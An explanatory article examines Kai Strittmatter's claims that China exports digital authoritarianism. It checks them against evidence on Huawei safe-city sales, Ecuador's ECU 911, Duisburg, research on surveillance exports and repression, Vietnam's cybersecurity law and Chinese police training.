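# Kai Strittmatter's warnings about China exporting digital authoritarianism

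## What Strittmatter says China is exporting

Digital authoritarianism is a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor and control its population. In *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, a 2025 report for the National Endowment for Democracy, Weber argues that China stands out among governments that do this for the types and volumes of data it seeks to gather for social control. Chinese companies also sell this technology abroad. The German journalist Kai Strittmatter included these sales in a larger warning, made between 2018 and 2021, that Beijing had rebuilt dictatorship with modern technology and was offering the result to other governments.

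Strittmatter, born in 1965, studied sinology in Munich, Xi'an and Taipei. He reported from Beijing for the Süddeutsche Zeitung, one of Germany's largest newspapers, from 1997 to 2005, then worked in Turkey. He returned to Beijing in 2012, the year Xi Jinping became leader of the Communist Party, and left in October 2018 to cover Scandinavia from Copenhagen. That same month, Piper published his book *Die Neuerfindung der Diktatur* ("The Reinvention of Dictatorship"). An English translation, *We Have Been Harmonised*, followed in May 2019, and an American edition, *We Have Been Harmonized: Life in China's Surveillance State*, in September 2020. Chinese internet users say a post has been "harmonised" when censors have removed it.

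The Digital Silk Road is the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, Beijing's programme for building infrastructure abroad. It covers networks, data centres, city systems and related services. Strittmatter writes about the whole initiative, which he calls the "New Silk Road" and counts as part of a plan for an international order closer to the Party's ideas. Two products recur in the debate, smart cities and safe cities. A smart city is a package of sensors and software that a city buys to run services such as traffic, energy and sewers. A safe city is a policing package that links cameras, emergency calls and often face recognition to a control room. *Watching Huawei's Safe Cities*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, sells face and number-plate recognition and social media monitoring under the "Safe City" label.

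The distinction between the two is loose, and Strittmatter uses "Smart City" for both. *Double-Edged Sword* (Hoffman, 2021) treats China's smart-city exports as a case of "sharp power", by which Hoffman means the power to limit information and distort politics in other countries. A list of smart-city customers can therefore include a town that bought only sewer sensors.

### How the argument runs

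For decades, many people in the West expected "change through trade," meaning that China's politics would loosen as its economy came to resemble theirs. In getAbstract's *We Can No Longer Afford the Naivety When It Comes to China*, an interview from autumn 2019, Strittmatter grants that they had some reason to. Deng Xiaoping had ended Mao's leader cult and one-man rule, and environmental, civil rights and religious groups, even sports clubs, were forming outside Party control. But the Party never gave up its claim to rule alone, and Xi acted on that claim by bringing back repression, the cult of the leader and the idea of the West as an ideological enemy.

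Strittmatter worries that Xi is combining 1950s-style communism with new technology. He says Xi has one leg in the past and has stepped with the other into artificial intelligence and big data, the very large collections of records that software can search for patterns. A simple return to the 1950s would not trouble Strittmatter much, since that kind of communism has already failed several times. The aim this time is to make the system outperform its rivals.

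Strittmatter argues that the technology works largely through what people believe about it. In 2018 the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, boasted that China's camera network could identify any of the country's 1.4 billion citizens within a second. Strittmatter told Zwald in *Every Single One of Them Is at the Mercy of the CCP*, an Asia Society interview of December 2018, that he did not think this was true but that it did not need to be, because people who believe they are always being watched police themselves. He takes the idea from Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, an eighteenth-century design for a prison whose inmates cannot tell when a guard is watching, and from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who used the prison as a model of power in general.

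Fear of surveillance depends on the threat of punishment. In KERA News' *Facial Recognition And Beyond*, an NPR interview from January 2021, Strittmatter described two friends who had agreed over WeChat, the app on which Chinese people chat, pay and deal with officials, to attend a poetry reading in support of students in Hong Kong. Police arrested them on the way there, and he had no doubt that the messages were the reason. So the cameras and apps are one part of the mechanism, and the other is a party that everyone knows can imprison people for twenty years without a real trial. A foreign government can buy the cameras, but whether they create the same fear there depends on what its own police and courts are able and willing to do.

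Strittmatter told NPR that the Party thinks its new instruments will make its rule "crisis-proof". The American edition of his book contains a case that counts against this belief. Early in 2020 Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor whom police had admonished for warning colleagues about a new virus, died of it. Surveillance did not prevent the open anger at the government that then filled Chinese social media. The Party regained control through censorship, propaganda and the detention of citizen journalists.

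If Xi succeeds, Strittmatter writes, autocrats everywhere will be able to buy "a new operating system" for their rule from China, probably with a maintenance contract. ChinaSource's 2021 review, *We Have Been Harmonized*, quotes that line from the book's opening pages. *Our future tech dystopia begins in China*, Duncan Hewitt's November 2020 review for The China Project, quotes the more famous line, that Beijing is "making the world safe for autocracy". The phrase reverses Woodrow Wilson's 1917 call to make the world safe for democracy. Strittmatter uses it as a statement, but it was already in circulation by mid-2019, when the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss posed it as a question in *A World Safe for Autocracy?* (Weiss 2019).

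### Sales, laws and norms

"Export" covers three different things in this warning, and proof of one is no proof of the others.

Strittmatter gives the most detail on the surveillance and censorship technology that Chinese companies sell to foreign governments. In 2019 he cited a count by the American think tank Freedom House and described how Huawei offers mayors face recognition at a special price. The American edition gives 102 as the number of countries that have received Chinese information controls.

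Strittmatter says some of the buyers copy Chinese legislation as well as buying the equipment. In the getAbstract interview, he spoke of half a dozen countries and named Vietnam and Saudi Arabia.

Strittmatter says Beijing is also working to change international norms. His main example in 2019 was the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva, where he sees China trying to put its own concept of human rights on an equal footing with the universal one. Hewitt adds another example from the book, China's attempt to set new rules for cyberspace.

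These claims involve different actors. In the sales Strittmatter describes, the company wants the contract and the mayor, in Karachi or Lagos, wants to reduce crime before the next election. In his account of the Human Rights Council, the Party is pursuing a policy. He connects the two on the premise that free private enterprise in the Western sense does not exist in China, so companies do what the Party wants. As evidence of close ties, he told Zwald that state funds are in many cases the largest investors in Chinese AI start-ups. He also cites iFlytek, a voice-recognition company that supplies BMW, Volkswagen and Toyota, which described its joint laboratory with the security authorities on its Chinese website but left it out of the English one. These ties show that a company cannot easily refuse the Party, but not that the Party ordered any particular sale. A company that would have to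 obey may still make most of its camera sales for profit.

Imitation is even harder to describe as exporting. Strittmatter writes in the preface that Russia, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Cambodia have long looked to Beijing as a role model in manipulating the internet and its users. A government can follow a model without buying anything from Beijing or being encouraged by it. The outcome may be just as bad for the people who live there, but a ban on exports would not prevent it because Beijing has exported nothing.

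### A tenth of the book

This material takes up little of the book. In the German edition, the chapter on China's influence abroad, "Die Welt", runs from page 237 to page 264, roughly a tenth of the text, followed by a nine-page closing chapter on the future. The chapter on artificial intelligence and cameras inside China is longer than "Die Welt". The American edition has the same structure. Joshua Huminski, who reviewed it for the Diplomatic Courier in April 2021, noted that only the last two chapters deal with the Party's conduct abroad. He was glad of this because he found the account of Chinese society more original.

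"Die Welt", whose subtitle translates as "how China exerts influence", covers more than technology. Strittmatter's examples include universities that accept professorships paid for by Beijing, scholars who censor themselves to keep their visas, and the "17+1", a grouping through which China funds projects in eastern and southern Europe. He writes that, thanks to Hungary and Greece, China is "now practically sitting round the table in Brussels".

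Strittmatter did his own reporting for the chapters on China. He visited the face-recognition companies Megvii and SenseTime, and he went to Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province where officials give each resident 1,000 points and add or subtract points according to behaviour. For the spread of the technology to other countries, he cites other people's studies, so his warning about exports is only as reliable as those studies.

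### What he wants the West to fear

Strittmatter told NPR in January 2021 that "we don't need to fear China" and that people should, if anything, fear themselves: "our fatalism, our resignation". He was already worried about the West when he began the book. According to Hewitt, he decided to write it on the day of Donald Trump's election in 2016, having heard in Trump and other Western populists the same manipulation of language that he knew from Turkey and China. In the preface, he imagines every European having to spend a year in Turkey, Russia or, best of all, China, and coming home with more courage to defend democracy.

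Strittmatter criticizes Westerners for complacency. He says they misread China for decades because they assumed markets would bring freedom, and that even now that they know better, they are giving up their own model "slice by slice" because they depend on Chinese business. The people he praised in 2019 had taken risks. Google employees persuaded their management to drop a censored search product for China, and Adam Silver, the NBA commissioner, defended a team manager's tweet supporting the Hong Kong protests and lost Chinese broadcasts over it.

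Strittmatter writes in the preface that the world "can and should continue to cooperate and do business" with China, as long as it knows whom it is dealing with. In 2019 he expected the main customers to be developing and emerging countries, and perhaps eastern Europe, rather than the rich welfare states of central and northern Europe. He mentioned, though, that Duisburg, in western Germany, had brought in Huawei for a smart-city plan. He leaves open whether the Chinese system can overtake the West.

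Strittmatter rejects the common claim that American and Chinese mass surveillance differ only in degree, and said in the getAbstract interview that he is regularly stunned to hear it. The United States has an opposition, critical journalism and independent judges, and he thinks it is no coincidence that it produced Edward Snowden, the contractor who in 2013 disclosed how American intelligence agencies collect data. He concedes that managers at American technology companies envy their Chinese rivals' freedom, but the law holds them back.

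This is a sound answer to the people he has in mind, but it weakens his own case. If courts and newspapers make the difference, then the same camera has different effects in Duisburg and in Riyadh, and the equipment alone cannot turn a democracy into a dictatorship. The answer also concerns only what a government may do to its own residents. When an American company sells such equipment to an autocrat, American courts do not protect the autocrat's subjects.

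### How reviewers received the warning

Reviewers praised Strittmatter's book. Naughton, in *Networked totalitarianism*, his Observer review of June 2019, called it the most accessible and best informed account so far of China's move from authoritarian to totalitarian control of its networks. He writes that an authoritarian regime has fairly limited aims and may hold managed elections, while a totalitarian one also seeks to control private life. By that measure, a government could buy large numbers of surveillance cameras and still be far from what Strittmatter describes. Lanchester (2019), in *Document Number Nine*, an essay for the London Review of Books, called the book "excellent", and Publishers Weekly's *We Have Been Harmonized* (2020) said that even veteran China watchers would learn from it.

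Hewitt praises Strittmatter's work but acknowledges that they were students together in Xi'an in 1986 and 1987. Huminski has no such tie, and he considers the possible export of these tools "the most alarming issue for the international community". Both repeat the export claim based on the chapters about China, without checking it against a country that has bought the tools.

The reservations came from smaller outlets. *We Have Been Harmonised*, a post on the personal blog Ethics and Culture, said that little in the book was new and that its merit was in bringing the material together. The ChinaSource reviewer, a Christian businessman living in China who writes under a pseudonym, asked readers to consider Strittmatter's concerns alongside the views of ordinary Chinese people, most of whom, in his experience, welcome the social credit system as protection against cheats. Strittmatter agrees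 that many support it, but he attributes this to propaganda and the lack of any public debate about privacy. He may well be right, but his explanation is difficult to check in a country without such a debate.

Social credit also looks like the most dated part of his account. The term covers a set of official schemes for rating and punishing untrustworthy conduct, but it is popularly imagined as a single score for a person's whole life. A contribution to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, finds that this image is neither close to Chinese law nor an accurate reflection of practice. It describes three separate parts, one of which is ordinary credit reporting like that in many countries. Strittmatter did hedge in December 2018, when he called social credit "one piece of the puzzle" and said that nobody yet knew what form it would take.

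He is less careful with numbers. In the autumn of 2019 he said that the authorities had refused blacklisted people international plane tickets more than 20 million times in 2018. In January 2021 he told NPR that more than 17 million people had been banned from flying in 2018. The number of refusals is not the number of people banned, because one person can be refused many times. He also gave his figures for exports from memory in interviews, so they too need to be checked against their sources.

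## How surveillance systems are sold abroad and what they change

In 2019, Strittmatter told getAbstract how a typical sale works. Huawei offers a city its "Smart City" package, which comes in modules ranging from wastewater control to face recognition in public toilets. Huawei's staff tell the mayor that sewers, traffic and energy alone would be fine, but they recommend adding comprehensive video surveillance with face recognition, at a special price, and say it will make the city safer overnight. The mayor accepts because an election is coming and the package costs much less than what competitors charge.

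Strittmatter is paraphrasing here. He names no salesman, meeting or contract, and he uses Karachi and Lagos as examples of the kind of city he means. But parts of the story can be checked, including the price.

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) puts Huawei's telecoms equipment at up to 30 percent below its competitors' prices, partly because of Chinese state subsidies. Credit probably matters as much as the low prices. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) describes a deal the Philippines signed during Xi Jinping's state visit in November 2018, under which Huawei and a Chinese construction company were to build a system of 12,000 cameras with a national command centre. The system would cost 20.31 billion pesos, or close to $400 million. China Eximbank, a state bank that finances exports, was to lend 19.11 billion pesos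 of that, so the Philippines would have had to find only 6 percent at the start. However, a purchase by the interior ministry during a state visit differs from one by a mayor worried about re-election.

### Ecuador's camera network

Ecuador's ECU 911 combines an emergency-call service with a national network of street cameras. According to AidData's *CDB provides $240 million loan to set up security service ECU 911*, the money came from the China Development Bank, another state lender, and was probably part of a $2 billion loan made in 2011. The terms were not generous, with interest of about 7.2 percent over eight years. Ecuador also had to pledge its oil. The state company PetroEcuador agreed to sell at least 72,000 barrels a day to PetroChina, which paid the proceeds into an account at the lending bank in China. PetroEcuador had to keep 130 percent of each quarter's repayment in that account.

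Ecuador accepted Chinese financing because it had few other lenders after defaulting in 2008. *The Impact of China's Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026), by the advocacy group Autonomía Digital, explains that Chinese banks then offered loans tied to Chinese suppliers. Taking the loan therefore largely determined which equipment Ecuador bought. Ecuador repaid the parent loan in September 2018, more than a year early, and AidData records a prepayment fee of $4.6 million. Ecuador thus paid for the surveillance system itself, and Chinese credit allowed it to buy the system sooner.

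The main contractor was CEIEC, a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned defence electronics group. It signed the contract for the second phase in December 2011, and the command centre in Quito opened a year later. The system grew to 16 regional centres and about 4,300 cameras, many of them from Huawei. In 2015 the Chinese embassy agreed to donate another $15.4 million in goods. Strittmatter talks mostly about Huawei and tells a story of a company courting a mayor. The Chinese state was more closely involved here than that story suggests, since a state bank, a state contractor and an embassy all took part.

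The cameras sent pictures to ECU 911's emergency centres. Diálogo Américas' *The Weight of China in Ecuador* cites a New York Times finding that ECU 911 also passed information to the intelligence secretariat, SENAIN, which used it to spy on opponents of President Rafael Correa. The magazine belongs to the US military's Southern Command, so it is not a neutral source, but Ecuador's own government confirmed the main point. Global Voices' *We are living under constant video surveillance in Ecuador* (2022) reports that President Lenín Moreno said in April 2019 that the service had been used for espionage under Correa, his predecessor. Moreno had fallen out with Correa, so he also had a motive to make the accusation. The accusation concerns an Ecuadorian agency spying on Ecuadorians. Diálogo Américas also quotes a researcher who fears that Beijing could access the data, but gives no example of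 this happening.

Strittmatter joked that autocrats would get their new operating system with a maintenance contract. Ecuador's contract lapsed, and by 2022 at least 1,100 of its roughly 6,500 cameras were out of service. US Treasury sanctions on CEIEC had made it impossible for Ecuador, which uses the dollar, to keep paying the company. When ECU 911 asked CEIEC to propose a substitute, CEIEC offered six months of limited support for $1.5 million. The old contract had cost $500,000 for a full year, so the new price was six times as high per month for worse service. Ecuador did not renew and began looking for Western suppliers. Much of the software and many of the manuals were in Chinese, and CEIEC had hired away several of the technicians who understood them.

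Ecuador's new 2026 rules require impact assessments for face recognition, limits on how long agencies keep data, and human oversight of algorithmic decisions. Autonomía Digital doubts that officials can easily apply the rules to a closed system that outsiders cannot audit. Meanwhile, several municipalities have built their own camera networks, again largely with Chinese technology.

### What became of Duisburg

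Duisburg, Strittmatter's example from Western Europe, produced much less. In June 2018 Huawei announced an agreement with the city's municipal IT company on a "Rhine Cloud" and smart-city services, following an earlier memorandum with the city (Huawei, 2018). The plans covered administration, port logistics, schools and traffic. Morris, Brady and Rauhala (2023) found them "on ice" in May 2023. In *Germany's 'China city' seeks new direction amid fraying ties*, Reeves (2023) reported for AFP that the city's China representative, Markus Teuber, conceded that nothing concrete had come of the partnership.

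Duisburg has given two explanations for not renewing its smart-city agreement with Huawei. *Germany's 'China City' Duisburg cuts ties with Huawei*, published by the South China Morning Post in November 2022, quotes officials as saying they would not immediately renew the expired agreement in light of relations between Russia and China. Eight months later, Teuber told Reeves that the reasons were "technical" and not political. The earlier statement seems more credible, since it came from the mayor's office at the time and Teuber's job was to keep up good relations with China. Whatever the reason, the city was able to end the agreement by letting it expire.

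### Eighteen countries, not thirty-six

Strittmatter was wrong when he told getAbstract that Chinese surveillance technology was running in 36 of the 65 countries in a Freedom House study. Shahbaz (2018) reports in *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism*, the main essay of Freedom House's "Freedom on the Net 2018", that Chinese companies had supplied such tools in 18 of the 65 countries. Representatives of 36 of the countries had attended Chinese trainings and seminars on new media or information management. The New York Times had given both figures correctly in April 2019, months before the interview.

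He also called the study "Freedom in the World", which is a different Freedom House report, and dated it to March 2018, although it covers events up to May of that year. He probably misremembered, but the mistake doubled the number of countries. China's foreign ministry dismissed the whole report as "without basis", according to DW.

His other figure, more than 200 cities with Huawei's system, is if anything too low. Carter and Carter cite a count of 230 cities by 2018. Huawei claimed over 700 cities in more than 100 countries and regions in its annual report for that year. Greitens notes that the company has reason to exaggerate, and expects the true number to fall somewhere between its figures and those of Western think tanks.

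Her own team searched corporate, government and media reports in four languages and found adoptions in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019, mostly towards the end of that period. She counts only safe-city platforms, so she excludes cities that have only bought Chinese cameras. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, has the newest count, with data up to 2021. The figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different things.

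| Source | What was counted | Period | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahbaz | Chinese surveillance tools, among 65 countries studied | June 2017 to May 2018 | 18 |
| Carter and Carter | Huawei projects of any kind | 2000 to 2017 | 64 |
| Greitens | Chinese safe-city platforms | 2008 to 2019 | at least 80 |
| Beraja and colleagues | Chinese surveillance AI deals, among the 100 largest economies | 2008 to 2021 | 83 |

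The products have also changed. A "city brain" combines data such as traffic camera footage, emergency calls and municipal records, and uses AI to recommend or make decisions for the whole city. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, started one in Hangzhou in 2016 to manage traffic, and in January 2018 it announced a version for Kuala Lumpur. Moving from a safe city to a city brain is a small technical step, because the platforms Greitens describes already draw on criminal records and other government databases. The political effect may be larger, since police can then use data the city collected for traffic lights. None of the counts above lists city brains separately, and the latest ends in 2021, so we can't tell from them how many foreign cities run one in 2026.

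### Demand, and the promise about crime

American critics tend to explain these sales by Beijing's strategy, which Greitens argues is half of the explanation. In her data, countries of strategic importance to China are more likely to adopt its platforms, but so are countries with high crime rates. Officials in Kenya, Ecuador and Myanmar justified their purchases as a way to control crime. The decision-makers are often regional or city officials with no responsibility for foreign policy, and warnings about Chinese power do not address the problem they are trying to solve. Huawei adjusts its marketing to local concerns, stressing extremism in the Middle East, crime in Latin America, and data management and the environment in Europe.

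She found no strong correlation between a country's level of democracy and its adoption of a platform. France and Germany had such projects, as did Laos and Saudi Arabia. On this evidence, Strittmatter's mayor is plausible. He buys because voters are afraid of crime, and Beijing does not have to persuade him.

It is unclear whether buyers get the drop in crime they are promised. Strittmatter repeats the promise himself, telling getAbstract that crime rates "will fall overnight" with comprehensive surveillance. He adds that poverty and injustice remain, but he does not question the fall in crime. Huawei's marketing cites successes in Kenya and Ecuador, but Greitens wrote in 2020 that rigorous evidence on what these platforms do outside China was "thin to nonexistent". The target in the Philippine contract was only a 15 percent reduction in crime.

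Ecuador's experience suggests that the promise was too good. AidData, citing the national statistics institute, reports that crime fell 11.8 percent between the system's introduction and January 2018, a modest improvement over several years. Homicides fell more steeply, and the government credited the cameras. But that decline is usually dated from 2009, before the first phase of ECU 911 was complete, and Autonomía Digital attributes it partly to police reforms and social programmes. An unprecedented wave of violence began in 2020, while the cameras were still in place. The cameras did not stop organised crime, though they may have helped a little, since these figures can't show what the homicide rate would have been without them.

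### What Huawei's equipment did to repression

The same problem, of not knowing what would have happened otherwise, affects the political claim. A dictatorship that buys Huawei equipment and then censors more might have done so anyway. Carter and Carter try to estimate the missing comparison. They use AidData's records of 153 Huawei projects, worth roughly $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, and a method called generalized synthetic control. The underlying model, leaving out the subscripts for country and year, is

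Y = β·Treated + δ·X + λ·f + ε

Y is a country's score for some form of repression in a given year. "Treated" changes from 0 to 1 when the country receives a Huawei transfer above a chosen value, and stays at 1. X stands for measured conditions such as national income, protests, coup attempts and electrification. The f terms are unobserved trends common to many countries, λ is how strongly each country responds to them, and ε is what remains unexplained. β, the quantity of interest, is the effect of the transfer.

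The method first estimates the common trends from countries that received no transfer. It then uses at least five years of scores from before each recipient's transfer to find the values of λ that best reproduce that country's history. It uses those values to forecast how the recipient would have developed without Huawei. The estimated effect is the difference between the forecast and what happened.

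The scores come from V-Dem, a project that asks country experts to rate political conditions. Carter and Carter look at four of them: website blocking, internet shutdowns, social media monitoring, and arrests for political content online. They analyzed autocracies (1,322 country-years) and democracies (2,163) separately. In autocracies, all four rose after the transfer of Huawei equipment. Blocking, shutdowns and monitoring increased by 20 to 25 percent of the average difference between an autocracy and a democracy, and arrests by about 10 percent. Ten years after the transfer, the effect on shutdowns had grown to about 35 percent.

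The finding of "no clear or consistent" effect in democracies is a fair summary for shutdowns and arrests, where the estimates are slightly negative. It is less secure for filtering and monitoring. With transfers of at least $250,000, filtering rose by 0.14 points in democracies, a statistically significant increase, and by 0.28 in autocracies. Monitoring rose by 0.21 points in democracies, significant only by a looser standard, and by 0.28 in autocracies. Democracies seem to have been protected more from the harsher uses of the equipment than from monitoring.

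In a further analysis, democracies with an active civil society, working courts and free media were less likely than other democracies to use Huawei equipment for repression, which suggests that these institutions provide the protection. Carter and Carter give the example of Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient, whose president set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data from other government bodies. He closed it after prosecutors raided his offices in 2020 and senior officials resigned. In Uganda, by contrast, Huawei engineers helped the police intercept the opposition politician Bobi Wine's messages and track his location, according to press reports that Carter and Carter cite. This fits Strittmatter's answer to those who equate American and Chinese surveillance.

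Carter and Carter call these results "plausibly causal" and offer considerable support for that description. More broadband or telephone lines in general did not have the same effect, and neither did Chinese aid or weapons, which makes it less likely that the experts simply assumed the worst wherever China was active. But the method cannot rule out that a ruler decided on a crackdown and ordered the equipment as part of it. Because the forecast is based on earlier years, it would not account for that decision, and the effects of the decision would be wrongly attributed to Huawei.

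The study also provides less evidence about cameras than its title might suggest. About 90 percent of the transfers by value went into communications, and all four outcomes concern the internet. The most likely mechanism is equipment inside the network that inspects passing traffic and can block it. Researchers have found such equipment in Huawei networks in 72 countries, and in use for censorship in at least 18 of them. Carter and Carter do not know what each contract contained, so they cannot distinguish a safe city project from a training course for students.

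### Who buys face recognition, and when

Beraja and colleagues studied face-recognition AI, which is closer to the product Strittmatter had in mind. They searched company announcements and news reports for international sales and confirmed 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China accounted for 250 and the United States for 215. Among the 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 and the United States to 57. To see whether this merely reflects China's size as an exporter, they compared it with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. China's lead over other exporters in the chance of trading with a given country at all was 47 percentage points larger for face-recognition AI than for those technologies.

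Relative to its other advanced exports, China was also 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American exports showed no such pattern. This seems to contradict Greitens, and also Carter and Carter, who found that population, low income and earlier Chinese aid predicted Huawei transfers while regime type did not. The difference probably lies in the goods. Every country needs telephone networks, and many cities want a control room, but face recognition especially appeals to governments that fear their own citizens.

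The timing supports this reading. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), the chance of a Chinese surveillance deal in the same year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nothing similar happened in mature democracies, with other Chinese technologies, or with American surveillance AI. Imports did not rise before the unrest, which the researchers take as a sign that unrest causes the purchases. The evidence is reasonable but not overwhelming, because the simplest estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers define unrest broadly enough to include news reports of investigations and expressions of disapproval. If they are right, the customers include governments that have just faced street protests as well as officials worried about crime, like Strittmatter's mayor.

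The evidence that surveillance imports damage democracy is only correlational. Across 46 autocracies and weak democracies, election quality declined more in those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Of the 21 countries with above-median imports during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 below the median. Beraja and colleagues think that governments tightening control buy surveillance technology, buy weapons and interfere with elections at about the same time, and they do not claim that the surveillance technology caused the decline. Countries that bought American systems during unrest showed a similar but less certain decline, which is another reason not to treat the Chinese equipment as the cause.

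## Training, copied laws and the rules of the internet

In his interview with getAbstract, Strittmatter said that half a dozen countries had imported Chinese legislation, a claim he took from the same Freedom House study whose figures he misremembered. Shahbaz supports him on Vietnam, writing that Vietnamese officials attended a Chinese training session in April 2017 and that a cybersecurity law which "closely mimics" China's followed in 2018. The only other countries whose laws he links to China are Uganda and Tanzania. He is more cautious about these two, where restrictive media and cybercrime laws passed after Chinese companies and officials became more active. His section on China's influence mentions Saudi Arabia only as one of seven countries represented at a three-week seminar for senior media staff from the Arab world. Saudi Arabia's main law on online offences dates from 2007, ten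 years before China's cybersecurity law took effect.

### Vietnam's law beside China's

The Vietnamese's *Vietnam's Cybersecurity Draft Law* (2017) compares the fourth draft of Vietnam's law with an English translation of China's, article by article, and calls the two almost identical. Both defined a category of critical information systems and gave the state a say in what equipment their operators buy. Both required internet users to register under their real names and companies to help the police. The Vietnamese draft was broader in places, since it also counted chemicals, medicine and natural resources as critical.

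Vietnam's National Assembly passed the cybersecurity law in June 2018, after thousands of people protested against it in Hanoi, Ho Chi Minh City and several provinces. By then it had gone through more than a dozen drafts, according to *Vietnam’s Controversial New Cybersecurity Law Raises Questions* (2018), a briefing by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. The adopted text no longer required a security assessment before data left the country. Vietnam has since replaced the law with a stricter one, which the law firm network Rajah & Tann Asia describes in *Law on Cybersecurity Comes into Operation on 1 July 2026*.

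| | China, from June 2017 | Vietnam, from January 2019 | Vietnam, from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data storage | Operators of critical infrastructure keep personal and important data in China | Online services keep users' data in Vietnam; foreign ones open a local office | Same duties |
| Content removal | Companies stop banned content at once when they find it | Companies delete it within 24 hours of an official request | 24 hours, or six if national security is at risk |
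| Police access | Companies give police and state security technical support | Companies hand over data on users under investigation | Within 24 hours of a request, or three if urgent |

Vietnam's storage rule is broader on paper than China's, because it covers ordinary online services as well as critical infrastructure, but it has been milder in practice. A 2022 decree applied it to foreign companies only in certain sectors, and only after someone had used their service to break the law and the company had failed to cooperate with the authorities. China expects companies to look for banned material themselves, while the 2018 Vietnamese law set a deadline for obeying requests. Such deadlines are not a Chinese invention. A year earlier, Germany had passed a law with a 24-hour deadline for obviously illegal posts that users had reported, although German courts can review what counts as illegal,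 which matters a great deal to the person who wrote the post.

Two governments with similar worries may write similar rules independently, so a resemblance between translations doesn't prove much. Drafting records that cite the original would be better evidence of copying, as would an odd provision that serves no purpose in the new country. Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security named China among the countries whose laws it had studied, along with Japan, the Czech Republic, South Korea and the United States. It also sent its draft to the government five days after China's law took effect. But The Vietnamese says it has no proof of copying, and the dates it gives weaken the link Shahbaz draws to the April 2017 training. The National Assembly had put the law on its agenda in July 2016 and the ministry had set up its drafting team in March 2017, so the project was under way before the training,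 though the training may still have influenced the text.

*Human Right Concerns in Vietnam's Cybersecurity Law* (Nguyen, Bui and Phung, 2022) traces the law's political origins to Vietnamese Communist Party resolutions and directives beginning in 2012. *Comparative Cybersecurity Law in Socialist Asia* (Bui and Lee, 2023) concludes that the Chinese law spread directly to Vietnam, but gives more weight to what the two states already had in common, including one-party rule and the view that rights come from the state. This seems the best reading of the evidence. It is fair to call parts of the 2017 draft "imported", but the word is too strong for the final law.

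The 2026 law is closer to China's in that companies must now detect and block prohibited content as well as delete it on request. Police may also ask for user data by email or telephone. More than 90 percent of lawmakers voted for the law, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes revised cybersecurity law, retains data localization rules* (2025).

China adopted some controls after other countries had. In 2018 Egypt began to require a licence from anyone with more than 5,000 followers on social media. Shahbaz traces this tactic to a 2014 Russian law on popular blogs. Iran and China introduced comparable rules in 2017.

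### Seminars and police academies

Officials can also bring methods of control home without changing any law. Shahbaz describes a two-week seminar on "cyberspace management" that China held in November 2017 for officials from Belt and Road countries. The visitors learned about such methods and also met a supplier, touring a company that sells software for tracking negative public opinion in real time and guiding opinion in a more positive direction.

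Police training is better documented. *China's Foreign Police Training* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz, 2025) identifies 863 courses that China gave to police and other internal security forces from 138 countries between 2000 and 2025. Typically, ten to thirty officers from one country spend a few weeks at a Chinese police college. They first hear about China and its police system, and often receive a volume of Xi's speeches. They then study a specialised subject and travel to another part of China to see police technology in use. The paper confirms 12,024 trainees and estimates just over 20,000 in all, assuming that courses without a published headcount were of average size.

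Much of this training covers ordinary police work. More than half of the 172 courses on crime dealt with drugs. Another 53 courses covered public order and protecting regimes and leaders, and some of the recipients are alarming. China has trained the presidential guard of the Central African Republic and Cuba's Black Berets, a unit notorious for suppressing dissent. In 2024 Xinjiang Police College taught Pakistani officers about China's "preventive counter-terrorism struggle in Xinjiang and its effectiveness". Other courses covered how to set up safe-city systems, and speakers from ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that sells them, taught at seminars in Shenzhen in 2022 and 2023.

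China also sends police abroad. In 2025 a Chinese team spent 190 days in Solomon Islands and visited more than 70 communities to promote the "Fengqiao experience", a Mao-era method of having neighbourhoods police themselves. The method requires no cameras, and promoting it there is probably the clearest case of China exporting a way of governing.

Many of these contacts rest on formal agreements. Zhuang, Greitens and Waltz (2026), in *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements*, found 205 agreements that China's Ministry of Public Security signed between 2006 and 2025, involving at least 74 countries and Taiwan. Transnational crime came up in 69 of the 170 agreements with a single partner and drugs in 61, while 52 provided for strengthening police forces, for example through training, equipment or technical support. The true total is higher, since Chinese sources in 2023 reported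 more than 400 agreements with 110 countries.

The ranking of partners is a poor guide to who follows China's example. Vietnam comes first, partly because the two countries' ministries meet every year to discuss crime and sign minutes that count as an agreement. The United States is among the top five, mainly because of cooperation on drugs and immigration.

The Strauss Center's *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025), by Greitens, Inboden and Klein, covers surveillance technology together with the other help China gives governments in controlling society. It makes sense to cover them together, since police need to know how to use the technology they buy. Researchers working with the Strauss Center reported in October 2026 that China had also built police training facilities in at least four countries: Nepal, Costa Rica, Samoa and Uzbekistan.

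None of these counts shows that a police force behaved differently afterwards. Greitens and her colleagues call the effect on recipient countries "largely unknown". To find out, researchers would need a comparison like the one Carter and Carter made for Huawei's equipment. It would have the same weakness, since a government that expects protests may be more likely to ask for riot-control training. Secrecy also makes the research harder. In 2022 an instructor at Xinjiang Police College suggested confidentiality requirements for foreign trainees because he feared that Western critics would seize on sensitive material.

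### Cyber sovereignty

China promotes cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state decides how to run and police the internet within its borders. Under this principle, censorship is a domestic matter and other countries should not object to it. The older arrangement, multistakeholder governance, gives engineers, companies and civil society groups a say alongside governments. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a group that campaigns for free expression, says China promotes cyber sovereignty both in existing international bodies and in ones it created for the purpose.

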